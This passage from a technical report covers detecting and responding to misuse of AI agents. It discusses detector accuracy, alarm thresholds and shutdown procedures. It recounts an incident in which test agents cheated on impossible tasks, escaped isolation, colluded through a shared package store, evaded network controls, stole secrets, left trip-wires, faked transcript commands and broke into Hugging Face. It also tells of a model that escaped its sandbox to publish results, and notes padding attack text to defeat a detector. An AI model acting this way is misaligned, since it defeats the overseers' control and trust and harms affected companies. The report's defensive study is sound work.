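Most of these tests rely on artificial attacks or faults, and a detector may learn to recognize signs of how the researchers made them. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated attacks, Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no normal runs. Searching for those phrases gave an AUROC of 0.998, but it would be nearly useless against an attacker who used other words.

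Abbasi and colleagues then trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, no better than guessing. One of these detectors, which used word frequencies, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. That score may be somewhat inflated, since Meta had already evaluated the judge's instructions on AgentDojo.

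A detector trained for a particular job can outperform a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared the two at finding agents that wrongly claimed to have completed a task. When each could flag 5% of runs, the trained detector found 51% of the false claims and the judge found 6%. The comparison didn't test misuse detection, but together with the transfer results it suggests that a trained detector is the better choice when an operator has plenty of labelled examples from the same agent, and that a judge is better for a new agent or a new kind of attack.

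The choice of model also affects how many false alarms a judge raises. AlignmentCheck flagged 17% of normal AgentDojo runs with Llama 3.3 and 4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, where the harmless runs include deliberately difficult cases, Claude had the higher false-alarm rate, at 31% compared with 22% for Llama.

The 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited have similar gaps. In test sets with both normal and abnormal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, far more than an operator would expect in normal use. Only one evaluation tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Adapting may be easy, because some detectors rely on details that an attacker controls. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious text in each attacked AgentDrift run reduced one detector's recall from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer text would still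 fool the agent.

For live detection, training should also include unfinished runs. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a detector trained on complete runs raised alerts later than one trained on the beginnings of runs. Operators don't need to label every step to train a detector for early warnings, since *PrefixGuard* learns to give them using each run's final outcome as the training label.

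There is very little evidence from live use. The closest is Anthropic's 10,000 real calls, which provide little evidence about missed attacks, and the company test of TraceAegis, which provides little about false alarms. The retailer should run a detector on its own logs for a few weeks without letting it stop anything. The retailer can then measure false alarms on ordinary sessions and recall on misuse that staff stage in a copy of the system, including some with tools and wording new to the detector.

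## Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors score each call or session, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless work. Because misuse is rare, even a small error rate on harmless calls can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### What share of alarms are real

Suppose 2 of the retailer's 20,000 daily calls are harmful attempts, and a detector catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 1.8 real alarms (2 × 0.9) and about 200 false ones (19,998 × 0.01), so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any detector:

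```
share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

Here p is the share of calls that are harmful (0.0001), r is the share of harmful calls that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that it flags. Catching every harmful call would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless call in 11,000.

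People who judge a test by its accuracy tend to overlook the base rate, p, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this idea to computer security. Axelsson assumed a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, at most about 2% of its alarms would be real. If it raised them on 1 in 100,000 and caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real.

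Even 58% may be too low. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested one with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would have raised 12 false alarms for every real one if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. The share of alarms that were real also depended on the harmless sessions, ranging from 3.9% if they all resembled attacks to 11.7% if they were all ordinary. A retailer that gets many odd but legitimate requests can expect a smaller share of real alarms than a test set of mostly ordinary sessions suggests.

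A threshold that works well in a balanced test is usually too low for live use. Advani, for example, chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a set with equal numbers of normal and faulty runs. Normal runs are more common in live use, so a larger share of the alarms at that threshold would be false.

### From calls to sessions

A false-positive rate of 1% per call sounds small, but the retailer's sessions average 20 calls. If errors on different calls are independent, the chance that a harmless session gets at least one false alarm is:

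```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 = 18%
```

That is about 182 sessions a day. For an agent that makes 200 calls in a session, the figure would be 87%.

Errors usually aren't independent, because a customer with an unusual request may cause several unusual calls. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of harmless calls, but a flagged call has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The false alarms then fall in about 10% of sessions. If the detector instead flagged every call in an odd session, they would fall in only 1%. It produces about 200 false flags a day either way, but an analyst who groups them by session has about 100 sessions to examine in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with 182 if errors were independent.

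An operator should therefore ask for the false-positive rate per session as well as per call. *E-valuator* (2025), for example, describes a method that limits the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run at any point, however many steps the run has.

### Accumulating evidence

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence before raising one. The CUSUM running total, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this. Its general form, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets it out, adds the logarithm of how much likelier each observation is under one explanation than under another. For misuse detection:

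```
S_new = max(0, S_old + log2(chance during misuse / chance during normal work))
raise an alarm when S_new ≥ h
```

Suppose the detector flags 1% of calls in normal work and 30% during misuse, because many calls in a misused session are still ordinary. A flagged call adds log2(0.30/0.01) = 4.9 bits. An unflagged call subtracts 0.5 bits, since log2(0.70/0.99) = −0.5. With h = 8, a session might go like this:

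| Call | Flagged? | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +4.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | No | −0.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | No | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | Yes | +4.9 | 8.8, alarm |

A single flag doesn't raise an alarm, but two close together do. If flags are independent, about 0.7% of harmless 20-call sessions reach 8 bits, so the retailer would get about seven false alarms a day instead of 182. However, detection is slower, with misuse taking an average of 7.5 calls to raise an alarm.

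That would be too slow for a single export, so stronger evidence should carry more weight. If a first-use rule flags 0.01% of normal calls but 30% of calls during misuse, one flag adds 11.6 bits, enough to raise the alarm immediately.

The calculation can be wrong if flags are not independent. If, as before, a flagged call has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 5% of harmless sessions reach 8 bits, or 50 a day. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated, so detectors based on these models are particularly likely to repeat an error.

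Setting h from real sessions is safer. Dubey recorded the highest score in each healthy run and chose a threshold that only a set share of those runs exceeded. This accounts for dependence without modeling it. The retailer has about 28,000 sessions in four weeks, so to get two false alarms a day, or 56 over that period, it would set h just below the 56th-highest session total.

Textbook default settings can cause too many false alarms when agents make many tool calls. In an example from bookdown's *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, common settings give an average of 465 observations between false alarms. That may suit a factory that measures a few samples an hour, but a single running total updated with each of 20,000 calls a day would produce about 43 false alarms daily.

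### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

A second remedy is to send only flagged calls to a slower, more accurate detector. At the retailer, a language-model judge would then examine about 202 calls a day instead of 20,000.

Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and results reported by gu-log imply that its second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls flagged by the first. If a judge at the retailer also cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real ones, about nine false alarms and 1.6 real ones would remain each day. Roughly one alarm in seven would be real, compared with one in 112 before. But the two stages together would catch 81% of harmful calls instead of 90%, because both stages have to flag a call.

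These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. In a simulation, Dubey compared judging every step with using a judge only when a lightweight monitor triggered it. The simulated judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. The two-stage system caught 82% as many failures as judging every step, with about 8% of the judge calls. Dubey then measured a real judge, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With those rates, the two-stage system caught only 43% as many failures as judging every step had in the original simulation.

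The judge and the monitor also missed different things. On one set of runs, the judge caught every case where the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases. Requiring both to agree would therefore miss 82% of the corrupted-data cases. The retailer can avoid this by letting very high scores from the first stage raise an alarm without the judge's agreement.

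### Thresholds that depend on possible damage

A wrongly released order look-up costs far less than a wrongly released export, so they shouldn't have the same threshold. Holding a call has a cost whether or not the call is harmful, while letting it run has a cost only if it is. The operator should therefore hold a call when:

```
probability of harm × loss if harmful > cost of interruption
```

Suppose an interruption costs the retailer $2 in staff time and customer patience. The losses below are invented.

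| Call | Loss if harmful | Hold if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one order | $1 | Never worth holding |
| Refund $40 | $40 | 5% |
| Refund $900 | $900 | 0.2% |
| Export the customer table | $1 million | 0.0002% |

With the detector from the first example, a flagged call has a 0.9% probability of being harmful and an unflagged call about 0.001%. The retailer should therefore hold a flagged $900 refund but let a flagged $40 refund through and add the flag to the session's running total. It should hold the export whether or not the detector flags it.

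The rule also calls into question the retailer's plan to review every refund over $50. A $2 review of a $60 refund is worthwhile only if more than one such refund in 30 is harmful. If harmful refunds are rarer than that, the retailer should raise the limit or review only flagged refunds. However, the loss should include what the agent could do next, since an agent stuck in a loop may issue hundreds of refunds.

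A detector's score must be adjusted for how rare harmful calls are before it can serve as the probability in this rule. Suppose a detector was trained on a set in which half the calls were harmful, and it gives a call a score of 0.8. If that score is accurate for the training set, the evidence favours harm by four to one. But if only 1 call in 10,000 is harmful in actual use, the probability that this call is harmful is about 0.04%. The operator should also estimate the rate of harmful calls separately for each tool, because harmful attempts are probably more common among exports than among look-ups.

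Some losses are hard to express in money, so an operator can instead rate severity on a scale and set one threshold for each band. Anthropic used such a scale to review flagged sessions. It ran from 0 for a fully reversible local change to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, and an act such as deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

Fixed prohibitions should apply before any score. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, rules that deny a call or require a person's approval apply before the automatic classifier. The retailer needs the same order so that a low score can't allow an export to a forbidden destination.

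### How many alarms people can review

Reviewing the original 202 alarms at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours a day, on top of the two hours for calls that already need approval. The retailer can instead set the threshold based on the time staff have available. If they have an hour a day and each alarm takes five minutes, the threshold should produce no more than about 12 alarms a day.

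Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and note that critical signals get lost among false alarms. Repeated requests can also make people less careful. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

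The retailer's staff may do better than testers in a study. But if they also stopped only 13.6% of harmful calls, holding a flagged call would prevent only that share of the expected loss. The hold would then be worth $2 only if the possible loss was above about $1,650, compared with $224 for a perfect reviewer. The retailer can measure its staff's catch rate by adding harmless test cases to the queue.

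### Replaying past sessions in time order

Before a detector can stop anything, the operator should test it on recorded sessions under the conditions it would have had live:

1. Fit the detector and choose its threshold on the earlier sessions, and test it on later ones. A random split would let the detector learn from events that hadn't happened yet.
2. Add staged harmful attempts to the later sessions, and record when each would do harm.
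3. Replay the records in the order in which they reached the detector, with their original delays. At each step, use only what had arrived by then. A call that is still running has an attempt record but no outcome.
4. Add the time needed to respond to each alarm, and check whether the response would have come before the harm.

The most useful measure is the share of harmful attempts that the detector flags before they take effect. Suppose it flags 45 of 50 staged attempts, but 15 of those alarms come too late. Its recall is 90%, but it could have prevented harm in only 60% of cases. With 50 attempts, the true share could plausibly be between 46% and 72%, so the operator should stage more attempts if the decision depends on where in that range it falls.

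The test also needs enough harmless activity to estimate the false-positive rate. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but this is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 500 were harmful, as at the retailer, about 70% of the detector's alarms could be false. The retailer's four weeks of records are much more informative, since even a per-call false-positive rate of 0.009% would produce about 50 false alarms in 560,000 calls.

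Someone should read a sample of the apparent false alarms, because some may be real misuse that nobody noticed. A replay can't show how an agent would have responded to a refusal, so the operator has to test that with a live agent in a copy of the system.

### Retuning after a change

A new model or tool can make an old threshold useless. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%.

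Raising the threshold until the number of alarms looks normal doesn't solve this, because the retailer could still miss most misuse. In a test with a new set of tools, Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions. The first detector's false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the second detector caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

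After any change of model, tool or agent instructions, the retailer should therefore repeat the staged attempts as well as the harmless sessions. Until it has done so, it can hold more of the calls that could do serious damage. Between changes, it should also watch the daily number of alarms. If the average is ten and alarms are independent, the chance of 20 or more in a day is only about 0.3%, so a day like that needs investigation. A sudden drop does too, because the detector may have stopped receiving records.

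## Acting on an alert in time

When a score passes the threshold, a program or a person has to act on the alert. The response can be as small as holding one call or as large as stopping every agent of the same kind. Larger responses prevent more harm but also interrupt more legitimate work. Even a large response may not stop a tool call that has already started.

### Five responses

| Response | What it prevents | What it interrupts | What happens to calls already running |
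|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one call | That call's effect | One step of one task | They continue |
| Pause the session | Any further calls in the session | One task, which can resume later | They continue unless something cancels them |
| Withdraw credentials | New access to the services that accept them | Every agent and program that shares them | They often continue, because many services check credentials only when a connection opens |
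| End the process | Further requests from that agent | The task, including any unsaved work | Local commands may stop halfway, and work on other machines often continues |
| Stop every similar workload | The same misuse in other sessions | Every task those agents are doing | The same, in many places at once |

Suppose the retailer's gateway has let the customer-table export start, and an alarm is raised 2 seconds after the request. Pausing the session stops the model from requesting anything else, but the database keeps sending the table. Ending the harness may not stop the export either, because the database is running it. To stop it, a program has to cancel the export in the database or block the connection to the outside account, and then check that the transfer has stopped. The program needs its own credentials, because withdrawing the agent's could otherwise prevent it from cancelling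 the export.

Credentials are easier to withdraw if each session has its own. If all 1,000 daily sessions share one database password, changing it stops customer service for everyone.

A pause can also fail to stop a call that the policy has approved but the gateway hasn't yet sent. So the gateway should check for a pause immediately before sending each call to the tool.

### The alerts around the Hugging Face intrusion

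In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack software through a specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Many agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for a way to cheat.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. They also used it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the main board and about 700 joined the attack.

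OpenAI's technical report gives these signals and responses, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Signal at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the internal network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
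| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of Artifactory late the previous day | Staff take Artifactory offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
| 8 to 13 July | None reported | None. The agents reach the internet on 8 July and break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool detects unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

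On 27 June, OpenAI had both a record and a working detector. Responders identified the message board and saw that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but they did not interpret this correctly. The suspicious traffic probably seemed less alarming once they knew it came from a cybersecurity test, where some suspicious traffic is normal. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with each other.

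It may also have been unclear who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't state whether the on-call staff could have stopped it themselves, but its new plan sets out who may pause or end an activity.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff opened an incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt Artifactory running less than five and a half hours later. They also closed the weakness that had given the agents administrator access. But the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again six minutes after midnight. OpenAI had again misinterpreted the problem. It repaired the software but did not change the conditions that led agents to attack it, such as the impossible tasks.

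Between 8 and 13 July, the agents' transcripts recorded their tool calls and their reasoning, in which many discussed their plans openly. OpenAI lacked a detector to flag this activity, because its existing monitors of model reasoning concentrated on internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. When an agent is refused and then succeeds by another route, there is good reason to pause its session.

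By 19 July, a detector had again raised an alarm, but more than five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running their container and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, so a slow response can put the detector at risk. OpenAI is now building software to halt every test of a given type, which suggests its responders also lacked a fast way to stop the runs once they had decided to.

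OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be the intruders until 20 July.

### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in the signals from its security systems. Several connected signals, rather than one decisive alert, revealed the intrusion.

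The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend. If so, Hugging Face had a record of the activity and a system that detected it, but nobody available to respond.

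Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, that the agent took from 9 to 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their explanation that they recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. The total therefore includes preparation before the break-in as well as actions inside Hugging Face.

The first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of the usual days because language models did most of the reading. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. An operator should find out before an incident whether its chosen model will process attack commands.

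### What stopping the agents achieved

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, but not all of them, stopped at once. The most important coordinators of the attack were among those that stopped. METR doesn't know why this happened, but thinks an outside process probably killed them.

Activity fell sharply, from 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The stop may not explain the whole fall, since the agents also weren't finding the information they were searching for. The agents that were still running copied private source code early on 13 July.

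An agent can keep running after its credentials are withdrawn. METR describes one that took the resulting error to mean the service was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered. Another, whose token for a different service had expired, considered creating a new one. An operator who withdraws an agent's credentials should therefore pause its session too, or the agent may look for another way to get access.

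Ending an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. Some agents set up automatic "trip-wires" to send information to the message board after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders have to find and remove such material before they let similar agents start again.

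Even finding every similar workload can be hard. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The retailer can avoid a search like this by keeping a current list of every agent, with its model, credentials and location, and a single off switch for each release.

### The 30-minute rules

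After the intrusion, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool calls, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools. It also adopted rules for responding to alerts:

- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
- The most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
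- If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The third rule is the most important because it would make stopping a run the default when responders are unsure. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

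But the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June had correctly established where the activity came from, and someone in a hurry could treat a known source as a harmless one. The retailer should define a false alarm as an alert about something that didn't happen or that an authorised person had approved. Tracing the activity to the customer-service agent would then not be a reason to continue.

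If notification and assessment each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before the pause. On 19 July, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. On 11 July, however, the agents averaged about 160 actions every half hour, so they could have taken around 320 before anyone stopped them.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in retrospect and gives no test results or error rates to support it.

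METR's timeline makes the claim plausible. Some agents were communicating through Artifactory by 17:00 on 8 July, and the main message board appeared about six hours later. Data first left a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could therefore have seen warning signs for more than two days before then.

METR did not test the claim, though. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's evidence shows that there was something to detect in time, but not whether the monitor would have flagged it or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised elsewhere.

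A language-model monitor may also fail to recognise such behaviour. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewing model did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. Better instructions helped somewhat, but METR still considered the model much less reliable than a human researcher.

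The transcripts were not always accurate. METR found at least 96 out of roughly 1,300 (about 7%) in which the agent had arranged for a different command to run from the one shown. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. Either way, a responder shouldn't dismiss an alert because the agent's transcript looks harmless, since a log made outside the agent's environment is a better check.

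Even a perfect monitor would only have paged someone. OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so how much an earlier page would help depends largely on whether staff follow the new pause rule.

### A monitor that can pause a session

In a separate project, OpenAI built a monitor for the long-running model that had tried to end every process on its pod. The monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session without waiting for a person to respond, and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

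One of the incidents behind this project shows why a pause can work well against slower misuse. The model was supposed to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this could not make the information private again, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Before publication, a monitor had up to an hour to recognise the attempts and pause the session.

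OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not publish the number of environments or the detection rate. It also notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a rerun, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment was imperfect. A rerun in which the model behaves better by chance is a weak test of the monitor.

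The severity ratings may also be too low. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to log in to machines belonging to other OpenAI employees without a good reason. The attempt failed, but another like it might succeed elsewhere.

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. It should rerun the old cases after each adjustment. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access to the model, but this was a short period of limited internal use.

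The retailer would need to change one part of this design by having an employee decide whether the agent continues. OpenAI's monitor asks the user, but the retailer's users are customers, and one of them may have caused the problem.

### Which responses must be automatic

The retailer has 5 seconds before the export starts to leak data. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is 360 times as long, enough for the whole export to run 20 times. A paging rule can't protect the customer table, though it may suit a research experiment that misbehaves over hours or days.

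A program must therefore make the first response whenever a person paged at night would be too late:

| Situation at the retailer | Time to harm | First response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to an outside account | 5 seconds | The gateway holds the call | Whether to allow it |
| A $40 refund every 5 seconds | Minutes, over many calls | The detector pauses the session | Whether to resume it and how to recover the money |
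| The same forbidden export in five sessions | 5 seconds each | The gateway holds all exports | Whether to stop that release of the agent |
| Unusual address changes | Hours, until parcels leave | An employee pauses the session | Which addresses to restore |

In 30 minutes, the agent in the refund loop would issue 360 refunds worth $14,400. A program that paused the session after ten refunds would limit the loss to $400, and an employee could then take half an hour to investigate without the loss growing.

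When a program stops a session, it should follow a fixed order:

```
when an alarm requires a session to stop:
    refuse new calls from the session
    page the person on duty
    cancel any running call that could do lasting harm
    withdraw the session's credentials
    check how each remaining call ended, and log its outcome
    save the session's log, files and conversation
```

The program can use the unmatched attempts to identify calls that may still be running. Saving the session comes last because it doesn't limit the harm, but it should happen before anyone deletes the container. METR found that many of the transcripts it reviewed lacked some activity, often because a container had reset.

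The employee who receives the page should be able to stop more sessions without asking a manager. Restarting them can require a second person's approval, since restarting one by mistake is usually more dangerous than waiting a few extra minutes. The retailer should also rehearse the whole procedure with a harmless export and measure the time until the data stops flowing, not just until someone presses the button.

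### Lost work and half-finished changes

Automatic stops can also do harm. An agent that has worked on a problem for three days may lose its progress if a program ends its process. If the retailer's agent has changed 2,300 of 5,000 addresses, a sudden stop leaves a mix of old and new ones. If it has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, an employee may pay the customer again.

An attacker might also cause stops deliberately. A customer who knows which words trigger the detector could type them to interrupt the agent.

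These are good arguments against killing processes automatically, but they are weaker against smaller responses. A held call hasn't changed anything yet. A pause between calls keeps the conversation and files, so the agent can continue after a false alarm. Suppose the retailer gets 12 alarms a day and each pauses one of its 1,000 sessions for five minutes. Customers would wait one hour in total, which is worth it to prevent a serious leak. A customer who triggers the detector on purpose would mostly interrupt their own session, as long as no single session can stop all the others.

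A pause can still leave related changes incomplete, so the operator needs a rule for each tool. The program should cancel an export immediately to keep the remaining data from being sent. It should normally let a short database transaction finish, since the database will apply either all of the change or none of it. A bulk address change can run in batches of 100 and stop after the current batch, with the log recording how far it got. If a refund has gone through but the order is still open, an employee can use the operation identifier to find the order and correct it.

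A pause can disrupt some tasks. A login may expire or an item may sell out while the agent waits, so the agent should check the current state again before it resumes instead of relying on what it saw earlier. The harness should also save progress on long tasks regularly, so that if an employee has to end one, the agent loses minutes of work rather than days.
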